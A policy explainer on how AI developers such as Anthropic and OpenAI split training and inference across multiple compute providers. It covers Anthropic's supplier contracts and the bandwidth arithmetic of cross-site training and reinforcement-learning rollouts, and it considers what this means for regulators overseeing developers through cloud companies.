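# How Splitting AI Training and Inference Across Compute Providers Affects Oversight

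## Training, inference and oversight through compute providers

A compute provider rents out compute, the processing power that AI developers need to train and run their models, which comes mostly from specialised chips. The best-known providers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and smaller specialists include CoreWeave. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own hardly any chips and rent from several providers at once. One of their models may therefore be trained and then run for the public on machines belonging to two or three companies.

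Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in detail in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments could enlist compute providers to help oversee AI developers, much as they enlist banks against money laundering. This is easiest to picture when each developer uses one provider. Developers have since spread their work across several providers, mostly for supply, price and reach, and the effect on oversight depends on which provider handles which part of the work.

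### One model, from first training run to public use

Larch, an invented developer, wants to build a large language model. The model will consist of weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how strongly each node in a network affects the next. The weights start out random, so the untrained model produces gibberish. Training is the computation that sets them. In the first stage, pre-training, Larch's software runs through an enormous body of text, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the real one, and slightly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

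Larch has no such chips, so it rents them from a company we'll call Provider A. Larch's engineers log in remotely, load their code and data, and start the job, while Provider A supplies power, cooling and the network. Heim and colleagues describe rental terms that range from on-demand machines, billed by the second or the hour, to reservations that last for months. Larch needs a long reservation, and it wants the chips close together because they must exchange results constantly.

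Laws measure training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the chip analysts use as a benchmark, can do roughly 10^15 FLOP a second at the precision common in training. At 34% of that speed, one chip performs about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so a run at the threshold would take about 38,000 chips. (Heim and colleagues give around 60,000 for the same period and efficiency, which looks high.) By either estimate, Larch needs tens of thousands of expensive chips for 90 days.

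Pre-training gives Larch a base model that has learned a great deal but is not yet very useful as an assistant. Post-training refines the model, partly through fine-tuning, which is more training on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt (called a rollout), and software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning therefore alternates between running the model to produce rollouts and changing its weights.

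Inference is running a model to produce outputs, whether the outputs go to the public, to Larch's own staff or into a training loop. To release its model, Larch copies the weights onto machines that can answer users' requests, and offers access through an app and through an interface for other companies' software. It can also provide the model to a managed model service, such as Amazon Bedrock, which lets a cloud company's customers use the model on the cloud company's machines. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that a developer may lack operational control of the compute behind such a service and be unable to move it to research.

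Inference uses a large share of AI developers' compute. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. Training also continues after release, since developers keep fine-tuning models that are already in use. The finished weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model without repeating the work that produced it.

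### Why regulators took an interest in compute

Policy researchers turned to hardware largely because chips are physical, while an AI model's data, algorithms and weights are easy to copy and hard to withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control AI more easily through compute than through those other inputs. Compute is detectable, because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. It is excludable, because a chip's owner can stop others from using it. It is also quantifiable, and a handful of firms dominate key steps of its supply chain, from chip design to fabrication.

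Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. That figure measures who owns chips, not who rents them out, and a good part of the total never reaches an outside customer. Meta, for example, uses much of its compute to rank posts and advertisements. The five companies may therefore be less of a chokepoint (something an activity cannot do without, so that controlling it gives control over the activity) than their combined share suggests.

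At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to Epoch AI's central estimates, and other companies owned nearly all of this hardware. Neither developer could train or serve a leading model for long without an outside compute provider. Google DeepMind's parent company owns the chips it uses, so the provider and the developer are effectively one firm. Heim and colleagues warned that such a firm has unusually strong incentives to slant its reports.

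The supply of chips can change within months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) described tight supply in May 2026, when the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% that year. By the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus. Compute can still serve as a point of oversight when rental prices fall, because a large training run still needs tens of thousands of chips. But a developer then has more providers to choose from. Epoch AI estimates that the five frontier developers using the most compute probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

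### Four roles for the provider

Heim and colleagues started from the problem that governments were beginning to require developers to report large training runs but had hardly any means of checking the reports. Compute providers could supply an independent view. They already meter customers' use for billing, typically serve several AI firms, and can ignore customers whose usage is too small to matter. Regulators have used private companies in this way before. Airlines must maintain security plans, keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse boarding in certain cases, and the four roles that Heim and colleagues gave compute providers follow the same pattern.

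As securer, the provider protects the model. If Larch trains with Provider A, Provider A has to guard the building and isolate the network so that nobody steals the weights. As record keeper, the provider keeps a record of who rented which machines and for how long, so that investigators can trace a model's history after an accident.

The verifier's job takes more effort. Suppose Larch declares that it is training several small models, each below the reporting threshold. Provider A would compare the declaration with its own data on chips, hours and network traffic, and flag any mismatch. This depends on workload classification, or judging from usage records whether a job is training, inference or something else. It also depends on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Finally, as enforcer, Provider A would refuse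 to rent Larch enough compute for a run above the threshold until Larch proved that it had notified the government.

Heim and colleagues rated some of these roles as much more feasible than others. They thought it highly feasible for providers to close a customer's account and to keep records, most of which they keep anyway. They expected ordinary security to hold off opportunistic thieves but not a well-resourced state. They thought providers could likely verify coarse facts, such as the size of a job and whether it was large-scale training, but could not tell which particular model a customer was running without looking at the customer's code or data. The ratings are based on published research and interviews with six commercial providers, not on a working scheme. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that they offer a conceptual model rather than a finished policy.

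Some later writers doubt that oversight through compute providers can go much further. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, which objects that KYC duties for cloud companies clash with privacy rules. The paper also questions whether monitoring the content of customers' activity on the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable. The duty could instead fall to others, including the developer itself.

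Three features of the 2024 proposal by Heim and colleagues matter when a developer uses more than one provider. First, they assumed that training a large system requires chips in one place. Second, they treated dividing work among providers as a way to evade the rules, and compared it to "structuring", in which a money launderer breaks one bank transfer into several small ones. Compute structuring means dividing or altering computing jobs to avoid a rule that depends on their size or kind. To address it, they proposed uniform reporting and a privacy-preserving way for providers to exchange information. Third, they excluded services that offer ready-made models, which include managed model services, from their definition of a compute provider, but allowed that the same roles could help if regulators wanted to cover them.

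### Four kinds of split

Larch can divide its work in four ways, and it needs no bad motive for any of them.

The simplest way to split the work is to train a model with one provider and run inference with another. Larch finishes training its model at Provider A, then copies the weights to Provider B, which has cheaper machines for inference or data centres closer to Larch's users.

Larch can also serve one model through several providers. It might run its own app on Provider B while Provider B and a third company, Provider C, each sell the model through their managed services. Many business customers prefer to buy from a cloud company they already use, so this brings in sales that Larch would otherwise miss.

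Spreading one training run over several providers is harder. In the usual method, data parallelism, each site holds a copy of the model, trains it on a different share of the data and regularly merges its results with the others'. Slow links between sites delay the whole run. Constantin (2026), citing a Bloomberg report, writes in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites, even though one company owned them all. Yet the 2024 premise that a training run's chips are all in one place now has exceptions. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet with one synchronisation every 38 minutes. INTELLECT-1 shows that the method works, but it was small by the standards of leading developers, so it is weaker evidence about whether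 Larch could afford the method at full scale.

A law-abiding developer may still want to train across more clusters. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. That source of growth may end around 2027. Developers could then make up the difference with more chips, and using more clusters is one way to get them.

In the last kind of split, Larch does reinforcement learning across two providers, generating rollouts with one and updating the weights with the other. Generating a rollout requires only a task and a copy of the current weights, so Larch could use idle inference machines at Provider B, send the scored rollouts to Provider A, and get new weights back for the next round.

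Larch can combine all four, and each bears on different roles.

| Kind of split | Roles under strain |
|---|---|
| Train with one provider, serve with another | Record keeping (training and use leave records at different companies); verifying (is the model in service the one that Larch reported?) |
| Serve one model through several providers | Securing (more copies of the weights); record keeping; enforcing (one provider's refusal leaves the others running) |
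| Spread one training run over several providers | Verifying (each provider meters only its own share); record keeping; enforcing |
| Generate rollouts with one provider, update weights with another | Verifying (part of a training job resembles inference); securing (new weights travel again and again) |

An official who has to oversee Larch faces three main difficulties. The customer is hard to identify because the name on an account may be Larch's, a reseller's or that of a cloud company selling Larch's model. It is unclear who would notice an incident if its traces are split between two or three companies. It is also unclear who could stop one, because switching off the model at Provider B leaves a working copy at Provider C.

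## Mapping which provider supplies which developer

The official needs to know who Larch's providers are before asking them for anything. Larch could provide a list. To check that list, or to make one without Larch's help, the official would start with what Larch has told the public and its investors, then look for the same contracts in the suppliers' filings. Press reports and sightings of the data centres, which are hard to hide, can fill some of the gaps.

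Anthropic is a good test case because in October 2026 it published a share prospectus, which describes a company's business and risks to potential shareholders. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the November version with everything Anthropic's suppliers, investors and hosts had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that year. Together, the filings covered eighteen relationships. Both parties named each other in only four, those with Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale and SpaceX. Only Anthropic named the other party in eight, only the other party named Anthropic in four, and neither named the other in two.

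Most suppliers named Anthropic only when the contract was large relative to their own revenue. Akamai, which Anthropic's prospectus never mentions, disclosed a contract worth about $1.66 billion a year, or 39% of its revenue. Google's contract is worth roughly ten times as much but is only about 4% of its parent company's revenue, and the parent's filings refer to "a private company". Amazon is an exception and names Anthropic even though the contract is small for a company of its size. Because securities law is concerned with what matters to shareholders, the largest providers, which an overseer would most want to hear from, can most easily leave out a customer's name.

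Satellite images of data centers provide a separate check. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, uses them to forecast, building by building, how much capacity each leading developer will have with each cloud provider. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) includes a public map of Anthropic's compute commitments, made to estimate the company's carbon emissions. Outsiders can evidently learn quite a lot about who supplies whom without any legal power to demand records, although satellite images don't show which jobs are running inside a building.

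### Anthropic's suppliers

Anthropic's largest firm commitments to cloud companies are to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It must pay the three companies a combined $276.2 billion or more, whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). It has also signed a series of deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

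These entries go out of date quickly. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) put the first SpaceX contract at $1.25 billion a month for more than 220,000 chips. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Amended* that by November the SpaceX deals came to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Microsoft's contract began as a $30 billion commitment in November 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and has since grown by half. The commitment to Google rose by $6.8 billion in one week between two versions of the prospectus, as Rijo (2026) noted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

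Besides the giants, Anthropic has deals with smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. It committed up to $86 billion to two of them, Nscale and Lambda, according to a draft prospectus reported by the Wall Street Journal and cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Nscale's share is $45 billion, according to the Chinese news service 财联社 in *冲刺IPO之际 Anthropic据悉豪掷450亿美元锁定AI算力* (2026), which leaves about $41 billion for Lambda. DCD's *Anthropic and Nscale in talks for second $45bn deal* (2026) reported that Nscale's share could double. Forkast also reports a contract with Volta Infra in Norway, and DCD's *Akamai signs $11.6bn compute deal with Anthropic* describes one for CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software. CoreWeave has also announced a deal with Anthropic, but Cape Fear Advisors found no mention of it in either company's filings.

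Under an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases some chips itself and puts them in dedicated buildings run by other companies, rather than using a conventional cloud. Broadcom leases it Google-designed chips. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) identifies Fluidstack as a company that develops and operates data centres for Anthropic. An overseer looking for a single provider at such a site would find a chip lessor, a building operator and possibly a separate landlord. The investor site inter.capital gives the power capacity of the Amazon and Broadcom deals.

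The table lists the main contracts. A dash means that the sources in that row do not give the detail.

| Supplier | Signed | Size | Term | Chips | Training or inference? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | March 2026, amended to October | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | Google TPUs | – | Sean |
| Amazon | April 2026 | At least $110.0bn; up to 5 GW | May 2026 to April 2036 | Amazon Trainium | Both | Sean; inter.capital; Anthropic |
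| Microsoft | November 2025, since enlarged | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | – | – | Sean |
| SpaceX | May to October 2026 | Up to $120.5bn | Through 2029 | Nvidia | – | Forlini |
| Broadcom | April 2026 (chip supply) | Over $160bn in leases; about 3.5 GW from the April deal | Five-year leases | Google TPUs | – | Parekh; inter.capital; Global Data Center Hub |
| Nscale | August 2026 | $45bn; 460 MW | Six years | Nvidia Vera Rubin | – | 财联社 |
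| Lambda | By October 2026 | About $41bn | – | Nvidia | – | Parekh |
| Akamai | – | $11.6bn | Seven years | CPUs | – | Cape Fear Advisors; DCD |
| Volta | – | $10bn; 133 MW | Six years | Nvidia Vera Rubin | – | Forkast |

The table lists a use for the machines only in the Amazon row. In its announcement of the deal, Anthropic called Amazon's cloud its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads". It also said that the agreement would expand inference in Asia and Europe and supply capacity for Claude, its family of models, in Amazon Bedrock. The word "primary" leaves room for training elsewhere. 财联社 describes SpaceX's Colossus sites as training clusters, but this doesn't establish how Anthropic uses them, because the same chips could also answer customers' requests.

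### Why the totals differ

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments run from $517 billion to $900.9 billion. Most of the gap comes from what each one counts, and when.

The lowest figure is a journalists' tally of deals from October 2025 onwards, published in The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. The Russian trade site ServerNews, in *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), relays that these deals came to 14.8 gigawatts and that Anthropic had reserved another one or two gigawatts earlier. The tally therefore leaves out the oldest contracts and everything signed after early September 2026.

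The $750 billion figure comes from the draft prospectus. According to Parekh, it combines about $450 billion of cloud contracts, more than $160 billion of chip leases through Broadcom, and up to $150 billion of deals still under negotiation. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives the same maximum but puts the cloud contracts at $475 billion or more, including $389.9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. The four October figures add up to exactly $389.9 billion if SpaceX's "up to $120.5 billion" is counted in full, so Kahn's minimum of $475 billion includes a SpaceX amount that could turn out to be lower.

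Anthropic's prospectus, made public on October 26, left the total for its commitments blank. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put it at roughly $800 billion. A week later Anthropic reported a total of $895.4 billion, which covers purchase commitments and leases of every kind, nearly all of them for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the figure from the November 10 amendment, $900.9 billion.

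Even the largest total, $895.4 billion, excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Adding those would take it past $1 trillion. But about $213.8 billion of that total may never be spent, because it depends on conditions such as a supplier finding finance or a site, or because someone has the right to end the contract. For instance, most of Lambda's contract lapses if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building.

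Some reported figures are doubtful. Forlini writes that Anthropic signed a $417 billion compute deal on December 31, 2025. Global Data Center Hub, reading the same prospectus, estimates that as of that date Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases that had not yet started totaled about $105 billion at most.

An overseer can't tell from any of these totals how much computing Anthropic can do. Nscale and Volta are both due to supply the same generation of Nvidia chips for six years, yet each dollar buys about 30% more power capacity from Volta. Anthropic also pays far more for chips it rents at short notice than for those it books years ahead. Most of the machines are not running yet. In an earlier post, Parekh put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, rising to a planned 5 in 2026 and more than 15 in 2028. For oversight, it would be more useful to record how many chips have been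 delivered and switched on, by site and month.

### OpenAI and Meta

The list of OpenAI's compute providers has to come mostly from announcements and press reports, and the deal sizes below are those given at the time. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, when it exchanged exclusivity for a right of first refusal on new capacity. It gave up that right in October 2025, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Under an amendment the two companies announced in April 2026, Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner, but OpenAI may offer all its products through any cloud.

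OpenAI added other suppliers as Microsoft's hold loosened. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that OpenAI would pay Oracle $300 billion over about five years. Amazon announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract with OpenAI that November, and the two companies added $100 billion over eight years in February 2026. CoreWeave's contracts with OpenAI had reached $22.4 billion by September 2025. In January 2026, OpenAI agreed to take 750 megawatts through 2028 from Cerebras, which makes unusually large chips that produce answers very quickly. In this case the companies named the workload, inference. Google's contract has no published price. Parekh put OpenAI's overall total at $750 billion in September 2026. The figure for Anthropic's draft prospectus is the same but comes from a separate count.

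Unlike both, Meta owns a great deal of hardware, but it also rents. In September 2025 CoreWeave disclosed a contract with Meta worth up to $14.2 billion through 2031, and press reports a month earlier described a six-year deal between Meta and Google worth more than $10 billion. Forkast reports preliminary talks about Meta supplying compute to Anthropic. If those succeed, Meta will be a developer, a cloud customer and a compute provider to one of its rivals, and a register that listed only one role per company would omit the other two.

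### Why developers split their work

Anthropic spreads its work across providers mainly because it has been short of compute. It told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and had underestimated its own needs in the past. According to Parekh, it also said it had asked its big cloud partners for more capacity than they would provide. A developer in that position signs with any provider that has chips. The surplus of servers that appeared in late November 2026 weakens this motive for new deals, but contracts that run into the 2030s will keep the work spread out.

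Price matters too, although splitting work across providers does not always save money. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term contracts. It described this compute as significantly more expensive than its long-term supply and partly blamed it for an operating loss. Anthropic plans to replace the expensive capacity as its own leased sites open. Until then it needs both kinds of supply, so it has more suppliers than it would in a calmer market.

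Different chips also suit different jobs. Anthropic runs its models on four families of chip, from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and spent years building software that assigns work among them. Forlini reports that this software lowers costs and makes the company less dependent on any one supplier. It also matters for oversight, because a map of which job runs where could soon become outdated if software can move work between providers as prices and queues change.

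Bargaining power is another motive for using several suppliers, which protect Anthropic if one becomes unhelpful. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all compete with Anthropic, which warned investors that these companies might put their own computing needs first or learn about its business from its usage. They are also its shareholders and customers. In its accounts, Amazon valued its stake in Anthropic at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon. Overseers worry that a provider with so much money in a developer may be slow to report it.

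Finally, developers split inference to reach customers who already use a particular cloud. They would still have this reason if chips were plentiful and cheap, so serving one model through several clouds is probably the split that will last longest.

### Training abroad and serving at home

Chinese developers have a legal reason to split their work. US export controls restrict the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China, but as of late 2025 a Chinese company could still generally rent them in a third country. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest models in South-East Asia, in data centres with non-Chinese owners. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data, and planned to take the finished model home.

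A company has clear reasons to then serve the model in China on domestic chips. Inference doesn't need hardware as tightly connected as pre-training does, most of the users are in China, and Beijing has pressed companies to buy Chinese chips. DeepSeek has adapted models to run on Huawei chips, but the Financial Times described it as an exception to the overall pattern because it trained in China on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled.

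The press reports offer better support for the claim that models are trained on overseas Nvidia clusters than for the claim that they are then run on domestic chips in China. The reports rely largely on unnamed sources, and they do not trace a named model from one to the other. If the pattern is as common as they suggest, the provider in Malaysia would hold the training records, the provider in China would hold the usage records, and no regulator could demand both.

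### What the public record leaves out

The largest gap is in the table's sixth column. Investors want to know what Anthropic owes, which they can learn from contracts. They care much less whether a given data hall was used to train a new model or serve customers in a particular month, so companies have little reason to publish that. Companies also have a reason to withhold it, since a rival could use it to work out how soon the next model is coming.

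The public record is also unclear about who operates the machines. Sean notes that Microsoft rents some of its chips from other companies, so a developer that contracts with Microsoft may be using chips in another company's building. Parekh describes a Texas site that Cipher, a former bitcoin miner, is building for Fluidstack, which works for Anthropic. Each additional company in the chain might hold useful logs, but might not know whose model is running. A list drawn only from the developer's own contracts will miss some of these companies.

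Privacy disclosures can reveal a few of these supply relationships. Companies that handle personal data often publish lists of subprocessors, the outside firms that process it for them. In July 2025, OpenAI's list showed that Google's cloud was helping to run ChatGPT. This method works for inference because it involves customers' data, but the lists need not include providers used only for pre-training.

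An overseer with legal powers could request the rest. The developer would regularly file a report showing, for each site, who operates it, which chips are running, how many chip-hours it used, and roughly how those hours were divided between training, inference and other work. Anthropic's allocation software presumably already holds much of this information. Providers would separately report the chip-hours they billed, and the overseer would compare the two sets of figures. If the developer left out a supplier, the overseer would find billed chip-hours with no matching entry in the developer's report.

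The comparison would catch omissions more reliably than false labels, because a provider's bill shows how many chips Larch rented and for how long, but not what it used them for. It would also fail wherever a provider was outside the regulator's reach or did not know who its real customer was. The returns would have to stay confidential, because Anthropic already worries about what its suppliers can infer from its usage, and publishing a breakdown would reveal that usage to all of them.

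## What moves between providers and what each provider can see

When Larch divides its work between providers, data has to move between them, whether a file, a stream of numbers, or users' questions and the model's answers. The amount of data largely determines which splits are practical. A provider can log only what happens on machines it runs, so what it can record depends more on the contract than on the amount of data.

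### What crosses the boundary

Suppose Larch's model has one trillion weights, each stored as one byte. The finished file is 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 100-gigabit-per-second link moves it in 80 seconds, and even a 10-gigabit business line takes only about 13 minutes. Provider B can then serve the model for months without exchanging anything more with Provider A. Adding Provider C takes another 80 seconds of copying, plus the longer job of adapting Larch's software to Provider C's chips.

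Larch may also want to move an unfinished run, for example because its reservation at Provider A is about to end. It then sends a checkpoint, a saved training state that contains the weights and the running averages the training software keeps for each weight. A common setup stores three four-byte numbers per weight, so Larch's checkpoint would be about 12 terabytes and take 16 minutes to send. If Provider B has similar chips, it could pick up the run the same day. Training with one provider and then another is therefore nearly as easy as separating training from serving, and each provider meters only its part of the run.

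The table gives rough sizes for Larch's model. The times assume that nothing else is using the link.

| Kind of split | What crosses | Size | How often | Time on a 100-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train with one provider, serve with another | Finished weights | 1 terabyte | Once per version | 80 seconds |
| Move an unfinished run | Saved training state | About 12 terabytes | Rarely | 16 minutes |
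| Serve through several providers | Finished weights to each; user traffic if Larch passes requests between them | 1 terabyte each; kilobytes per text request | Once per version; constantly | 80 seconds each; almost nothing |
| Spread one synchronised run over two providers | Proposed changes to every weight | 2 terabytes each way | Every 10 seconds | 160 seconds |
| Generate rollouts remotely | Rollouts one way, weight updates the other | A few gigabytes each way | Every training step | Under a second |

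### Why one synchronised run is hard to divide

In ordinary data-parallel training, the sites have to merge their proposed changes to every weight at each step. If each proposed change takes two bytes and a step lasts 10 seconds, each site has to send 2 terabytes per step. That is 1.6 terabits a second in each direction, or sixteen times what the 100-gigabit link can carry. On that link, Larch's chips would spend most of their time waiting, and a 90-day run would take about four years. In a 90-day run at full speed, each site would send roughly 1.6 million terabytes, compared with one terabyte for the finished model.

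The figure of 1.6 terabits a second also holds only if the sites can keep sending while they compute. If they have to finish computing first, and Larch will accept a delay of only 5%, each exchange has to fit into half a second, which requires 32 terabits a second.

One company can build such a link if it controls both ends. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* uses the same 5% limit to design a hypothetical run for a model 72 times the size of Larch's, spread over 23 sites and 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The run would need 6,000 terabits a second between neighbouring sites, about 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable, but the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Distance would matter little, because a signal crosses the whole network in about 24 milliseconds. Under the same assumptions,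 a single pair of fibres carries about 51 terabits a second, more than Larch needs.

Such links are already on sale. *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026), a notice from WEKA, reports that WhiteFiber, an AI infrastructure company, has joined sites 83 kilometres apart at 136 terabits a second. WEKA is one of WhiteFiber's partners in the project.

For Larch, the bigger obstacle is probably that Providers A and B are separate companies. They would have to lay or lease a dedicated line between their buildings, reserve chips for the same weeks, and make different chips and network software work together. A fault at either company would stop the chips at both. AWS's *Tenet 4. Do not spread contiguous workloads across clouds* advises customers against this kind of arrangement, and recommends bulk transfers rather than constant connections if they must do it. Amazon has an interest in keeping all of a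 customer's work, but the advice fits the arithmetic because finished weights and checkpoints are bulk transfers, while a synchronised run needs a constant connection.

### Training across sites in practice

Large developers have trained models across several sites for years, mostly within one company's network. Google trained Gemini synchronously across several of its own sites, with each group of 4,096 chips holding a copy of the model, according to *Multicluster training*, a page of technical notes. Epoch AI reports that Google similarly split Gemini 2.5's training between nearby buildings, and that Nvidia tested the method in May 2025 on a 340-billion-weight model, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

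Power is the main reason to spread training across sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* put the largest runs of 2025 at well over 100 megawatts and cited projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030, which few places can supply. In November 2025, Microsoft's *Infinite scale* announced a dedicated network linking its new Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager described "a network of sites supporting that one job". *Infinite scale* doesn't name a model that Microsoft or a customer trained across both sites, so it is better evidence that Microsoft can train this way than that anyone has. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reported that a year later Google and the network suppliers Cisco and Marvell were still pursuing links between regions, because clusters of more than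 100,000 chips were outgrowing the power and cooling of single sites.

Developers can also reduce the traffic. In a family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before exchanging updates with the others. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes a version tested at Google that divides the weights into 24 fragments. At each step, every site sends one fragment to a central program, which merges the versions it receives and returns the result while the sites keep training. The program doesn't wait for every site, so a breakdown at one no longer halts the rest.

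Applied to Larch's model, this would mean sending a twenty-fourth of 2 terabytes every 10 seconds, or about 67 gigabits a second. The 100-gigabit link could carry that. Using four bits for each number instead of sixteen, as an earlier version of DiLoCo did, would bring it down to about 17 gigabits. (Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, needed about five bits in a simulation, but on a tiny model.)

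Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google used this method to train a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, more than 20 times faster than conventional methods would have allowed. In experiments by Douillard, Rush and colleagues, models of up to 9 billion weights scored about as well as conventionally trained models. The researchers also combined two generations of Google chip in one run, which matters to a developer whose providers have different hardware.

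These results weaken the bandwidth argument considerably, but they don't settle whether Larch could divide a run between two rival companies. The 12-billion-weight model is about eighty times smaller than Larch's, and Google owned all the sites. Earlier versions of DiLoCo also wasted some compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites research in which going from one group of chips to eight reduced performance as much as cutting training compute by a third.

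Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the largest pre-training runs spread across many owners' machines had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the biggest models. The compute used in these runs had grown about twentyfold a year, but Epoch AI did not expect them to catch up this decade. It also thought leading developers were unlikely to adopt this approach because they can afford more efficient data centres.

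### Reinforcement learning with remote rollouts

Reinforcement learning is much easier to divide. The machines that generate rollouts don't need to exchange anything with one another at each step, and the text they send back is small. Ten thousand rollouts of 30,000 words each come to about 2 gigabytes. The machines can also use slightly old weights, often two to five steps behind, so a slow connection needn't leave chips idle. According to *AuroraRL* (2026), the bottleneck across regions is sending new weights to the rollout machines rather than exchanging changes among trainers.

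Developers have also found ways to reduce that traffic. A single step of reinforcement learning changes the weights so little that most of the stored numbers stay the same, so the trainer can send only the changes. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports that this cuts the data by a factor of up to about 100 while giving the rollout machines exactly the same weights as the trainer.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, did this with a model about the size of Larch's. In the training run described in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor updated the weights on its own training cluster, while another company, Fireworks AI, generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. After every step, the trainer uploaded the changes to the weights, a few gigabytes of data, to shared Amazon cloud storage. Each rollout cluster downloaded the changes and rebuilt the full weights, with no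 direct connection to the trainer. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL is cheaper than you think* quotes a description of the run as using "3 (sometimes 4) different clusters around the world". Fireworks AI sells this service, but Cursor's report confirms the basic design.

Several companies may each hold part of the evidence about a single training run. In Cursor's case, the training cluster held the record of weight updates, Fireworks AI ran the machines that produced the rollouts, and Amazon stored the files that passed between them. Cursor also ran the coding tasks on ordinary processors in four regions. Anyone investigating the run would have to match the times of uploads, downloads and rollouts across these systems.

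The rollout provider may do most of the computing. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project that trained a 32-billion-weight model with rollouts from more than 800 machines, the rollout side used four times as much compute as the training side, according to Epoch AI. If Larch copied that ratio, Provider B would supply 80% of the compute for this stage, though it wouldn't update the weights. It would also hold a complete copy of Larch's unreleased model and receive a new version at every step, so an intruder could steal the model from either provider.

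The machines that generate rollouts may be the same ones that serve the public. *TensorHub* (2026) tests a setup with trainers in one data centre and rollouts in another, using a small model and 24 chips, and gives spare inference capacity as the reason for the split. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) describes ROSE, a system that borrows chips from serving users to generate rollouts. A provider of such machines might bill Larch for the same hardware all day while the work switches between answering users and generating rollouts to train the next model.

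### What providers record

Heim and colleagues also sorted the records that compute providers can hold, apart from customers' identities, into four layers. Each deeper layer reveals more about the work.

The top layer is the bill, which records what hardware Larch ordered and how many hours it used. Every provider keeps this record, and Larch would find it very hard to falsify. The bill gives an upper limit on how much computing Larch could have done with that provider.

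Providers also routinely measure power and network traffic to spot faults and manage capacity. These records would let them distinguish the 80-second transfer of a finished model from the constant flow of a synchronised run. They can use such patterns to infer the kind of work, though the flow is much smaller if the developer uses DiLoCo. Heim and colleagues thought customers could disguise their jobs from this kind of monitoring, but probably only by running them less efficiently.

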